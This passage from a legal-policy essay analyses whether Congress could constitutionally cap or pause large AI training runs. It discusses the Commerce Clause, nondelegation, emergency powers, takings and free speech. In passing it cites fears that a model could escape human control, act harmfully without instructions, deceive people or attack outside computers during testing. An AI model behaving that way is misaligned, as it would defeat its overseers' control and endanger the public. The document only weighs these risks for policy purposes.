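| Filburn's excess wheat | none | $277 |
| Training run of 10^25 operations | 6.9 million | $13.9 million |
| Training run of 10^26 operations | 69 million | $139 million |
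| Training run of 10^27 operations | 694 million | $1.39 billion |

Prices have risen more than twentyfold since 1941, so Filburn's excess would be worth about $6,000 today. The run at the threshold still costs more than 2,000 times as much. The table also leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments. The Civitas Institute, a Texas think tank, says a single training effort may last three to four months and use hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing.

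A training run's cost is only a rough guide to its effect on commerce. A developer could spend $14 million on a model that nobody uses. The developer would still buy chips and electricity, often from other states, but a church may also buy its bricks from another state, and few judges would let Congress regulate worship on that basis. The government would do better to rely on the model's effect on the market once it exists.

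### A model for sale

Training a model to sell is production for commerce, which Congress has been able to regulate since *Darby*. In *Raich* the Supreme Court called the activities regulated by the drug statute "quintessentially economic" because they involved producing, distributing and consuming commodities with an established and lucrative interstate market. AI models have such a market too. It would probably not help a developer to argue that it sells a service rather than a commodity, since the Court has also treated lending money as economic.

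The class is all developers that train above the threshold in order to sell, and their customers live in every state. The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* points out that training also draws on data from across the internet and on data centres in many places. In *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, Frazier (2025), a law fellow at the University of Texas, told a House subcommittee that developers could not afford 50 training runs, one for each state's rules. A change made to satisfy one state would therefore alter the model everyone else receives. Frazier was arguing against state regulation, but his point also shows that a single run usually supplies the whole country.

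A Commerce Clause challenge by this developer would be very weak. A court could uphold the limit without aggregating the developer's training run with anyone else's, and only a return to the clause's original meaning, as Justice Thomas reads it, would clearly change the result.

A developer could also challenge a ban on superintelligence by arguing that Congress cannot regulate trade in a product that does not exist and has no established market. But superintelligence would compete with AI services that people already buy, and a developer would presumably build it for that reason. Congress also caps the manufacture of drugs before they reach the market, although no court has relied on this to uphold a similar law.

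### A model for the developer's own use

Suppose an investment firm trains a model with 10^25 operations to choose its trades and never lets an outsider use the model. The firm is the closest match to Filburn, who fed his wheat to his own animals and sold the milk and eggs. It produces a model and uses it in a business, so its conduct is economic under both *Lopez* and *Raich*.

Both market effects that Jackson found in *Wickard* are present here. A firm that uses its own model buys less from other developers. If the model's work would cost $30 million a year at market prices, and the firm would otherwise have bought half of it, other developers lose $15 million a year in sales. Filburn displaced purchases of about 60 bushels, worth some $70, on the earlier assumption that he would otherwise have bought wheat equal to a quarter of his excess.

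The model also overhangs the market, as Filburn's stored wheat did, because the firm could sell it or a thief could steal it. This comparison favours the government, because Filburn could sell each bushel only once, whereas anyone with the model's files can copy them. A single privately held model could eventually supply the whole market, which no single farmer could do.

The firm would reply that models, unlike wheat, are not interchangeable. If nobody sells a model that can do the same job, the firm displaces few purchases by using its own. Congress also would not be supporting the price of AI, so lost sales would not undermine a pause. The Court faced a similar difficulty with marijuana in *Raich*, yet it held that production for home consumption, "be it wheat or marijuana", substantially affects national supply and demand. The Atlas Society's *Medical Marijuana and the Law* quotes this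 passage.

The government's best argument, as with feed wheat, would be that developers could evade a pause by training as much as they liked while it lasted and releasing the results once it ended.

The class of firms that train large models for themselves has few members, but each can have a large effect. A challenge by one of these firms would be somewhat stronger than the seller's but would probably still fail.

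### A model given away

A university or charity that publishes a model for free is not outside the commerce power just because it has no sales or profit motive. The caregivers who grew Angel Raich's marijuana charged her nothing, but the Court still treated their growing as economic. In *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997), a dispute about a nonprofit summer camp in Maine, the Court saw no reason to exclude nonprofits from the commerce clause, whether a federal law relies on the clause or a state law violates it.

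Free models also compete with paid ones. If a million people used the university's model, and one in ten would otherwise have paid $20 a month for a commercial service, the companies would lose $24 million a year in sales. The class of noncommercial developers that publish models above the threshold is probably small because few universities can spend $14 million on one run. But any number of people can use a published model, so its effect may be far larger than one would expect from its developer's budget.

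Some of the best support for this comes from opponents of regulation. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) warn that a New York law could end free access to AI models for every American, at an "immense" cost to interstate commerce. They add that the developer of an openly published model cannot block its use in a particular state. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and they were arguing about the limits on state power. Still, if losing free models would harm interstate commerce, it is hard to argue that those models are not part of that commerce.

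The university's commerce challenge would therefore be weak, and it would do better to argue that publishing a model is protected speech.

A university that trains a model, studies it and deletes it has a stronger case. It distributes nothing and probably takes no sales from anyone. It could argue that research is not commerce, and that *Lopez* rejected Breyer's attempt to treat schooling as commercial. The government would answer that the statute limits production, whatever its purpose. Congress already caps the manufacture of drugs for scientific research and requires universities to have federal licences for research reactors. Such regulation is long established, but universities have had little reason to challenge it, so these laws are only modest evidence of what a court would decide.

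Calling a training run "research" would help a company much less. Most commercial laboratories do research to develop products, and drug companies do the same without escaping federal regulation. The result for the university's deleted model would probably depend on the rest of the statute. A court could uphold the limit as part of a law controlling the whole AI market, since the model might leak or the university might change its mind. It would have less reason to do so if Congress had regulated only training.

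### Fine-tuning at home

A hobbyist who fine-tunes a published model at home would spend about $139 on computing, half the value of Filburn's excess wheat, so in this case the government does need the aggregation principle.

If 100,000 hobbyists each did the same, together they would use

100,000 × 10^20 = 10^25 operations,

the same amount as one run at the threshold. Measured by computing, the class would have to be very large to matter. But a hobbyist may also cancel a subscription because his own model now does the job, or post the altered model online for others to use. Perault and Ramaswamy describe how developers increasingly build new models from existing ones, so a version made at home could become the starting point for a commercial product.

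Whether someone who fine-tunes a model for private use is engaged in economic activity depends on how much weight a court gives the dictionary definition in *Raich*. He produces something and consumes it, as Monson did, but O'Connor's objection about windowsill gardening applies fully to him. Who belongs to the class is also open to dispute. The combined effect is plainly substantial if the class includes everyone who trains or modifies a covered model, but it might be slight if the class includes only people who fine-tune for private use.

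His challenge is the strongest of the four, but under present law he would probably lose if Congress had regulated the AI market as a whole, because under *Raich* courts should not create exemptions from such a statute. He would have a good chance against a law that banned training but left the sale of models unregulated, since Scalia's reasoning would not support that law. He would probably win if the Supreme Court accepted the rule that Ream's lawyers want for local, noncommercial conduct.

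Large developers would gain little from the same victory. A run that costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and supplies customers across the country can have a substantial effect on interstate commerce by itself, as the steelworks at Aliquippa did in *Jones & Laughlin*. Congress therefore doesn't need to aggregate training runs to regulate most frontier models. Aggregation matters mainly for home fine-tuning and for research models that never leave the laboratory.

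### The feared catastrophe

Members of Congress who want a pause are not worried about lost subscriptions. They fear that an advanced model could help someone build a weapon, or escape human control. Opponents could therefore compare the law with those in *Lopez* and *Morrison*, because the harm lies at the end of a long chain:

1. A developer trains a model that turns out to have dangerous abilities.
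2. The developer's safeguards fail.
3. Someone misuses the model, or it acts harmfully without instructions.
4. The resulting attack is severe enough to disrupt the national economy.

For illustration, if each of the four steps has a one-in-five chance once the earlier steps have happened, the chance of the whole chain is 0.2^4 = 0.0016, or one in 625. If the attack would cost $1 trillion, the expected cost of the run is $1.6 billion. Breyer would probably think this more than enough for Congress to act. The size of the number would not satisfy Rehnquist. The same method could justify federal control of biology lessons, since a pupil might one day make a dangerous pathogen, and in *Lopez* he rejected reasoning that would let Congress set a national curriculum.

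Rehnquist also did not say how many steps in a causal chain are too many. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on turning legal rules into formal logic for AI systems, breaks the *Lopez* test into separate factors but leaves open whether a causal chain is "too attenuated". A developer's lawyer could credibly argue that the chain here is too long.

But the link to commerce is training's effect on the AI market, which does not depend on any disaster. Training a model for a business is economic activity. In *Lopez* and *Morrison*, the government had to trace a chain of harm from the conduct to commerce because carrying a gun and assaulting someone are not economic activities. The feared catastrophe is only Congress's reason for acting, as the warming climate is for the limits on refrigerants, and courts have not reviewed such motives under the commerce clause since *Darby*.

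This answer is good for companies but weaker for the hobbyist and the university that deletes its model. If a court found the hobbyist's or the university's conduct noneconomic, the government would have to rely on the fear of catastrophe to link that conduct to commerce, and *Morrison* would be a serious obstacle.

The government could try to avoid that obstacle by relying on Rehnquist's second category, which lets Congress protect the instrumentalities of interstate commerce even from local threats. Power lines and communications networks that cross state borders probably qualify. A model able to shut them down would threaten interstate commerce directly, and the hacking incidents that Sanders and Casar cite would help show that the danger is real. But a threshold of 10^25 operations is a crude way to identify such models, and it would be even cruder if applied to a hobbyist who trains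 a large model to write poetry.

### Suspending a whole market

Opponents could also argue that the power to regulate commerce does not include the power to destroy it. Barnett's study of the Constitution's original meaning gives this some support. He concluded that to "regulate" trade among the states meant to make it regular, by setting rules for how people conduct it, and that the word also included prohibition only in foreign trade.

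The Supreme Court has not accepted that distinction. In 1903 it upheld a ban on carrying lottery tickets across state lines. It confirmed in *Darby* that Congress may exclude goods from interstate trade, and in *Raich* it upheld a nearly complete ban on a drug with a large market. Congress has also ended most production of CFCs, which many industries used.

An older precedent for suspending trade is the embargo Congress passed in 1807, which kept American ships from sailing to foreign ports and cost New England merchants heavily. A federal judge in Massachusetts upheld it in *United States v. The William* (1808), reasoning that Congress could use the commerce power for general national policy as well as for the benefit of trade. The embargo concerned foreign commerce, so the case does not rebut Barnett's argument, but it shows that a suspension can be a regulation even if it ruins people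 in the business.

National Prohibition is a better example for opponents. The country amended the Constitution in 1919 to ban alcoholic drinks, which suggests that many people thought Congress could not ban their production by ordinary law in peacetime. That view was reasonable under *Hammer*, which treated manufacture as a local matter. The example is much weaker after *Darby* and *Wickard*, and Congress later banned marijuana without an amendment.

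A pause on training would also be less complete than any of these bans, because the market would lose new products but developers could still sell models they had already trained. A permanent ban on superintelligence would prevent one market from forming but leave the rest of the industry in place. The economic loss might be serious enough to persuade Congress to reject a pause, but under the modern cases it doesn't put the pause outside the commerce power.

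### Arguments borrowed from the fight over state laws

Scholars have written little about whether the Commerce Clause would permit a federal pause on training. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider a federal approval system, modeled on aviation, drug and nuclear regulation, that could control training as well as release. They examine legal risks involving free speech, administrative law, due process and equal protection, but not the commerce power. In *Federalism & Algorithms*, Rubenstein discusses when federal law displaces state AI laws and what states may do if Congress does nothing. He treats Congress as able to set national standards, but questions whether the country agrees enough about AI for Congress to set them wisely.

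Most commentary on AI and the commerce clause comes from a campaign to stop states from regulating AI development. Frazier told Congress that regulating frontier models belongs "squarely and exclusively" to the national government. Frazier's *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority* describes training two versions of a frontier model, one for California and one for everyone else, as a billion-dollar undertaking. Perault and Ramaswamy likewise think Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2024) called AI development "plainly interstate commerce".

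According to the law firm MBHB's *Constitutional Collision*, the federal government's 2026 National AI Framework similarly describes AI development as an "inherently interstate phenomenon". MBHB cites *Raich* to explain why states would have difficulty challenging Congress's authority.

These authors mostly want less regulation, but their premise would also support a cap. If training is national commerce when a state tries to regulate it, it is still national commerce when Congress limits it. The Supreme Court said in *Hughes v. Oklahoma* (1979) that commerce has the same definition in both kinds of case. Frazier even wants the federal government to govern the "direction and pace" of AI advances, which could include slowing them.

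In *The Obstruction Doctrine*, Frazier (2026) argues that the Constitution bars states from obstructing national markets. The subjects he says need national treatment include who may develop leading models, how, and when. But he says the doctrine is "not a backdoor to federal power". If a state law is invalid and Congress has no enumerated power to replace it, no rule applies.

He is right that a limit on the states does not automatically create a power in Congress. But that matters little for frontier training, because the government would defend a cap with the same facts he uses against state laws. One run produces a model for the whole country, its developer cannot practically make separate versions, and restrictions in one place affect customers everywhere, so the effects on interstate commerce are substantial.

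The industry would also have trouble abandoning the premise. Congress needs a listed power to override state laws, just as it does to impose a cap. If a developer persuaded the Supreme Court that training is a local activity outside the commerce power, Congress could no longer use that power to protect the developer from California's or New York's rules on training. *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward*, from the industry group American Innovators Network, claims "clear authority under the Commerce Clause" for the federal law the group wants. Government lawyers could quote that phrase to defend a law the group would oppose.

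People on the other side of the argument also accept much of this. Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025) opposes a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, yet says that Congress "clearly has the power to regulate AI". It objects that the ban would give orders to states without regulating any private party, which the Supreme Court held unconstitutional in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case on sports betting. A training cap would not have this defect because it would regulate developers directly.

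This broad agreement is encouraging for anyone drafting a cap, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the commentators were arguing about state laws. Few of them had any reason to examine a hobbyist's computer or a university's unpublished model, whereas a company facing a suspension would pay lawyers to look for such exceptions.

### Other powers Congress could use

If the Supreme Court narrowed *Wickard*, Congress could regulate the equipment instead of the training. Large runs need advanced chips, nearly all of which cross a state or national border. Congress could ban interstate sales to unlicensed buyers under *Darby* and restrict imports under its power over foreign commerce, where even Barnett accepts prohibitions. It could also condition sales on the buyer's agreement not to use the chips for a run above the threshold.

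Enforcing that condition long after delivery might raise Thomas's objection in *Hemani* that an earlier journey proves little. The government could cite *United States v. Sullivan* (1948), in which the Court upheld the prosecution of a Georgia druggist who took pills shipped from another state and put them in boxes without the required warnings. But he was reselling the pills, and a developer that uses its own chips is not reselling them. Sales restrictions would also not cover chips that developers already own.

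Congress could also regulate training through cloud providers, because a developer that rents chips is buying a service, often from a provider in another state. It could require providers to refuse or report very large runs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) explains that an existing law lets the president control transactions with foreign persons during a declared national emergency, but that the government has limited ability to oversee domestic customers through cloud providers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) concludes that a full system for licensing hardware, training and release would probably need substantial new legislation. A rule that applied only to cloud providers would not cover a developer with its own data centre, though a federal tax on compute would at least reach that developer.

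A treaty could give Congress a separate basis for a cap. Lower courts had held that Congress could not regulate the hunting of migratory birds. The United States then made a treaty with Britain to protect birds that flew between the United States and Canada, and in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) the Supreme Court upheld a statute that carried it out. If the Senate approved a treaty limiting large training runs, Congress could rely on *Holland* to enforce the limit, even against a developer whose activity was otherwise beyond Congress's power. No such treaty exists, and approval would take two-thirds of the senators voting.

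*Bond v. United States* (2014) makes this route less certain. Carol Anne Bond put irritating chemicals where a woman who had become pregnant by Bond's husband would touch them, and the woman suffered a minor thumb burn. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Six justices avoided the constitutional question by holding that the statute did not cover such a local crime without a clear statement from Congress. Scalia, Thomas and Alito would have held that Congress had no power to apply the statute to her.

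*Bond* would cause few problems for a limit on frontier developers if the treaty and the statute both expressly covered large training runs. International control of powerful AI is a far more natural subject for a treaty than the domestic quarrel in that case. A hobbyist could still cite *Bond* to argue that the statute doesn't cover him unless Congress plainly says so.

Congress also has powers to declare war, raise armies and provide a navy, and the Court has let Congress use these powers in wartime to restrict production and trade. Ten days after the armistice of November 1918, Congress passed a law that barred people from making beer and wine and from selling liquor until the armed forces had demobilised. The Court upheld the ban on whiskey sales in *Hamilton v. Kentucky Distilleries & Warehouse Co.* (1919), although the fighting had ended, because the country was still dealing with the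 war's effects. In *Woods v. Cloyd W. Miller Co.* (1948), Jackson agreed that the war power supported rent control after the Second World War, but he was uneasy about how far such reasoning could go and warned that this was the federal power most dangerous to free government.

A peacetime limit on AI training would stretch these precedents. Nuclear licensing is a closer comparison, because Congress has controlled private production of weapons material in peacetime for decades. The defence argument would be strongest for models that can help build weapons or attack military networks. It would be hard to apply to a university language model that exceeded 10^25 operations, unless Congress had evidence that models of that size could be turned into weapons.

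## Limits from outside the commerce clause: delegation, property and speech

A court that accepted Congress's power to cap training runs could still strike down the cap on other grounds. Congress might have left too much of the decision to an agency, or restricted speech that the First Amendment protects. A developer could also claim that the cap takes its property, and the government might have to compensate it.

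### How much Congress may leave to an agency

The Constitution gives the legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not hand that power to anyone else. But Congress may let an agency work out the details of a law if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided in June 2025, the Supreme Court asked whether Congress had made clear both the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority.

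The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects contributions from telecommunications companies to subsidise service for people who might otherwise go without it. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that the contributions were taxes and that Congress therefore had to set a numerical limit on them, such as a cap or a fixed rate. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three, because Congress had told the FCC to collect what was "sufficient" to support the subsidy programmes, and that was limit enough. The law firm Venable (2025) points to the Court's observation that a numerical limit may not restrain an agency at all. Congress could have set a ceiling of $5 trillion and still left the FCC with "boundless power".

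A compute threshold could have the same defect. Suppose a statute let an agency choose any figure between 10^20 and 10^30 operations. The lower figure would cover fine-tuning at home, and a run at the upper one would cost more than $1 trillion at the rates used earlier, so the range would give the agency almost no guidance. A statute with no number could guide the agency better, for example by requiring it to set the threshold at the lowest level at which tests show a model can help someone attack the power grid.

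The refrigerant allowances raised a similar question, because Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency only to allocate them "in accordance with" the act. RMS of Georgia, a small refrigerant company, argued that this gave the agency no guidance on who should receive them. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit disagreed in *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025). Judge Florence Pan found guidance in the act's history. Congress had modelled the act on the earlier programme for CFCs, in which the agency gave allowances to existing companies according to their market share, so Congress evidently expected the agency to do the same.

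On 22 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined the company's request to hear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power* (2026). Such a refusal does not mean that the justices agree with the ruling.

A training cap might be harder to defend than the allowances. Pan treated the division of a fixed total as a technical issue that needs little guidance, whereas an agency that chose the threshold would decide how much training the country allows. Congress must also give more guidance when an agency's decision affects the whole national economy. And AI has no earlier federal programme that a court could use to infer what Congress meant. But the modern cases are lenient. The Court has upheld a law that told an agency to set air-quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health", and Congress could write a similar instruction about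 dangerous models. It could also list factors for the agency to consider, as it did for the tobacco quotas in *Mulford*.

A formula would make the new department's power to adjust Sanders's threshold of 10^25 operations easier to defend. If developers needed only a third as much computing each year to reach the same level of ability, Congress could tell the department to divide the threshold by three annually. After two years it would be

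10^25 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 operations.

The department would then have to estimate only the rate of improvement, instead of choosing how much AI development to permit. But the cap would soon cover much smaller developers. At the earlier rates, a run at the new threshold would cost about $1.5 million.

Drafters also have to consider what happens if a court strikes down part of the statute. In the refrigerant case, an environmental group argued that if the court struck down the power to allocate allowances, nobody could make HFCs, because the act bans production without an allowance. Pan replied that Congress would not have enacted the ban without the allowances, so the ban would be invalid too. A court might say the same of a pause that lasts until a department has written its rules. To reduce the risk, Congress could provide that the original threshold stays in force if a court strikes down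 the power to change it.

Congress may not give the decision to a private body either. The Court accepted the FCC's use of a private company to help run its subsidy programme because the company gave only non-binding advice, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Outside experts could therefore test models for a federal department, but the department itself would have to decide whether a developer may train.

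The Court has struck down statutes for delegating power with too little guidance only twice, both times in 1935, and one of those cases was *Schechter*. The Harvard Law Review's comment *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* recalls that four justices signalled support for a stricter doctrine in 2019, but the Court has not adopted one. An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation suggests that the justices have lost interest because they now restrain agencies in other ways. Courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute, and they can apply the major questions doctrine.

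### Why a president could not easily act alone

If Congress would not pass a cap, a president might try to impose one under an older statute, most obviously the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). Once the president has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, the act lets him "regulate" or "prevent or prohibit" many kinds of dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

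In 2025, President Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs on imports from all trading partners. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that the act did not authorize the tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts's majority opinion is based on the act's wording. None of the act's nine verbs refers to taxing, and the government could not identify any statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. The majority did not try to define what else a president may do under the act.

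Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, but only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined him in this, so that part of the opinion is a plurality view and does not bind lower courts. Under the doctrine, judges hesitate to find an extraordinary power in vague statutory language, because Congress would normally grant such a power clearly. The three justices refused to make an exception for emergency statutes. They quoted Robert Jackson, who wrote *Wickard* and warned in a 1952 case on the seizure of steel mills that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The other three members of the majority thought ordinary interpretation was enough to decide the case.

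The majority's reasoning would be less of an obstacle to a training ban than it was to the tariffs, because IEEPA does mention prohibitions. A president could probably use the act to stop a foreign company from renting American chips, but would struggle to stop an American developer from using chips it owns, because the act covers only property with some foreign interest and threats that come mainly from abroad.

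The major questions doctrine would add to his difficulties. In *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, published by the Yale Journal on Regulation, New York University lawyer Max Sarinsky concludes from the justices' votes that most of them would apply the doctrine, if at all, only when the claimed power is new, would transform the official's role and has great economic and political significance. A general cap on training would meet all three conditions, since it would turn a law on foreign threats into a licensing system for an American industry.

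The cap might lose by more votes than the tariffs did. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented with Thomas and Alito, argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, but he accepted it for major domestic actions by the executive. If the three dissenters regarded a training cap as domestic, six justices might demand clear authorisation from Congress.

A president who lost under one statute could try another. *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that Trump reimposed some tariffs under different laws and that opponents have challenged those too. For AI, that other statute might be the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Joe Biden used in 2023 to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations. But requiring a report restricts developers much less than forbidding the run, and Congress wrote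 the act to secure supplies for national defence.

A new statute that expressly capped training would largely avoid the problem. The doctrine could still matter in marginal cases, for example if a department with power over training tried to control how customers use existing models.

### When a pause becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A developer that won a takings claim would normally receive money rather than permission to train, so the clause affects the cost of a cap more than Congress's power to impose one. The government must pay when it physically takes goods, such as the raisins in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A cap leaves the chips with their owner, who would have to show that the restriction is severe enough to amount to a taking.

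For most such claims, courts use the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above the station, which was a protected landmark. The Supreme Court found no taking, after considering three factors:

- **Economic impact:** how much the rule costs the owner.
- **Investment-backed expectations:** whether the owner had put money into the property in the reasonable expectation of using it in the way the rule forbids.
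- **Character of the government's action:** whether the government has invaded the property or has only adjusted rights for the common good.

The Court compared the owner's loss with the value of the whole property, and not just the airspace above the station.

The closest precedent for shutting down an industry is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co* (1958). In October 1942, a month before *Wickard*, the War Production Board ordered gold mines that it considered nonessential to close. The board wanted equipment, and above all skilled miners, to move to copper and other scarce metals. The mines had to stop breaking new ore within seven days and end nearly all operations within sixty, though they could keep their buildings and tunnels in repair. The board exempted small mines and heard hardship appeals. The order lasted almost 33 months, until June 1945.

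Several mine owners demanded compensation, and the government put its potential liability at $30 million to $60 million. Justice Harold Burton, writing for the majority, held that the government owed them nothing. It had not occupied the mines or used their equipment, and an owner who loses the most profitable use of his property is not always entitled to payment. Burton also stressed the war, calling temporary economic restrictions "insignificant when compared to the widespread uncompensated loss of life" and freedom that war demands.

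Justice John Marshall Harlan, whose grandfather had dissented in *Knight*, thought the owners should be paid. He said this was the only wartime order that by its terms shut down a lawful and productive industry. The government got the idle mines it wanted, so he would not make compensation depend on whether it had formally taken possession by "planting the American flag on the mining premises". He described the owners' loss accurately, but his argument alone would require payment for a great many ordinary laws, because any prohibition gives the government what it wants. Harlan partly met that objection by pointing out that the board had singled out a small group of businesses.

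Suppose that Congress pauses training for a year while a firm with 30,000 chips is halfway through a run of 10^26 operations. At the earlier rates the run would cost $139 million, so the firm has spent about $70 million on it. The chips would rent for

30,000 × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $526 million a year.

The firm can save the half-trained model and resume later. Meanwhile, it can use the chips to run finished models or rent them out for work below the threshold. If a glut of idle chips cut the rent to $1.20 an hour, the firm's chips would earn about $315 million, 40 per cent less than at the normal rent. Measured against five years of earnings at the normal rent, the chips' working life, the loss would be 8 per cent. The firm would prefer to count only the unfinished run, which might become worthless if foreign rivals overtook it. But a court following *Penn Central* would probably consider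 all the chips, or the whole business, and find the loss too small to be a taking.

The firm would have a stronger argument based on its expectations. Drug makers have worked under federal quotas for decades, but AI developers have never needed a federal licence to train a model. A firm that bought its chips before anyone proposed a pause could reasonably expect to use them. The character of the action would favour the government, because a pause is meant to prevent harm and applies to everyone above the threshold. Harlan's complaint would have some force, though, if only a handful of firms trained at that scale.

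The firm would also have to prove that the pause caused its loss. Three gold-mining companies lost in the lower court because they could not show that they could have kept operating without the order. A developer that was already short of money or electricity would have the same trouble.

In peacetime the government could not rely heavily on *Central Eureka*. *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) would be a better precedent. There the Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking and that the *Penn Central* test applied, but it added that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special scepticism. Delay is also more expensive for a chip owner than for a mine owner, because chips lose value as better ones appear, while gold stays in the ground until the mine reopens. A pause as long as the gold-mine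 order would use up more than half the working life of a chip that lasts five years.

A permanent ban takes more from the owner, but the government does not necessarily have to pay compensation. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915) the Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking that, by the owner's account, cut the value of his land from $800,000 to $60,000. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979) it let the government ban the sale of eagle feathers that traders already owned. A ban on superintelligence alone would probably cost developers less than a permanent limit on all large runs, since they could still use their chips to train other models. They usually could not claim compensation for profits they had hoped to make from a system they had not built.

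The claim would be stronger if the government ordered a firm to delete a model it had already trained. Even then, the government could cite *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), in which the Court held that Virginia did not have to compensate owners for the value of ornamental cedars it had ordered them to cut down, because the trees spread a disease to apple orchards. Congress could also choose to pay, as it did when it ended the tobacco quotas.

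### Whether training a model is speech

The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech. If a court regarded training as ordinary conduct, it would ask only whether the cap was rational. If it thought the cap restricted speech regardless of its content, it would apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial government interest and a reasonably close fit between the cap and that interest. If it thought the cap targeted the content of speech, it would apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

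The best precedents for developers are challenges to 1990s rules that required a licence to export encryption software and treated posting it online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that source code can be expressive, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, and that the licensing rules were an unlawful restraint on publication. The Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the court never issued a new decision. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. But it recognised that code also makes a computer do things, and that the government may regulate this function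 under intermediate scrutiny.

These decisions help someone who wants to publish a model more than someone who wants to train one. Nobody reads the operations in a training run, and the result is a file of numbers that even the developer cannot easily interpret.

A developer could reply that the First Amendment also covers the means of producing speech. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used. Minnesota exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only a few large papers paid, and the Court objected to singling them out. A language model depends on computing power roughly as a newspaper depends on ink and paper, and a compute threshold also applies to a few large producers.

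The government would answer that developers use large training runs to make models that write software, predict protein shapes or control machines, so a limit on computing does not single out expression. It could cite *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), which let New York close a bookshop because people used the premises for prostitution. The closure stopped book sales there, but the state was acting against conduct unrelated to books. *Arcara* seems the better comparison for a general threshold, though the newspaper case would be more useful against a law that limited only language models.

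Few courts have considered whether a model's output is itself speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself. Judge Anne Conway, in Florida, declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge in California ruled against a state law on deceptive AI-made election material. The two rulings are compatible because a person who uses a model to make a parody is speaking, whether or not the model's output is itself speech. Users would have only a modest speech objection to a pause on training, since they could keep using existing models.

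A compute threshold would therefore probably face intermediate scrutiny at most. The standard test comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which a man burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. A law passes if Congress has the power to enact it, it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it restricts no more expression than that interest requires.

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court unanimously upheld a law that made the Chinese company ByteDance sell TikTok or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed without deciding that the law restricted speech, and applied intermediate scrutiny. It upheld the law because Congress had good reason to stop China from collecting data on some 170 million American users, a concern that did not depend on what they posted. The Court also gave considerable weight to Congress's predictions about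 national security.

A threshold of 10^25 operations likewise applies whatever the developer wants the model to discuss, and preventing a catastrophe is at least as important as protecting users' data. The developer's best argument would be that the threshold is a poor fit, because it covers many harmless models and Congress might protect the public by controlling release instead. The government would need evidence that controls on release would come too late, such as incidents in which models attacked outside computers during testing. With that evidence, a court would probably uphold a temporary pause.

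A ban based on capability is harder to classify. A court could treat one ability named in Sanders's bill, self-modification, as a function, like the working of encryption code in *Junger*. Two others, deceiving people and explaining how to build a weapon, depend on what the system's words communicate, so a developer could argue for strict scrutiny. Under that test, the government would have to show a compelling interest and prove that no less restrictive rule would serve it.

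That burden is heavy but can be met. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court upheld a federal ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even though whether people broke the law depended on what they said. A ban on systems that give substantial help with biological weapons could well survive on similar reasoning. A ban on every system able to deceive probably would not, because it could cover harmless programs, such as one that plays poker. The compute threshold is therefore easier to defend under the speech cases, although a well-drafted capability test would better separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

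The bill would also require approval before public deployment, which resembles a licence to publish. Courts distrust such licences, partly because an official can silence someone by delaying. The *Bernstein* panel objected that the encryption rules lacked firm time limits and prompt judicial review. Congress could add both to the bill, along with written standards for approval. These safeguards would matter most to a university that wanted to publish a model free of charge, since its case would be closest to Bernstein's.

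### Vague definitions of superintelligence

Because Sanders's bill would send some offenders to prison, it would also have to satisfy the due process rule against vague criminal laws. A criminal law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and must not leave prosecutors to set the standard themselves. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down the part of a sentencing law that covered crimes posing a "serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges could not apply it consistently.

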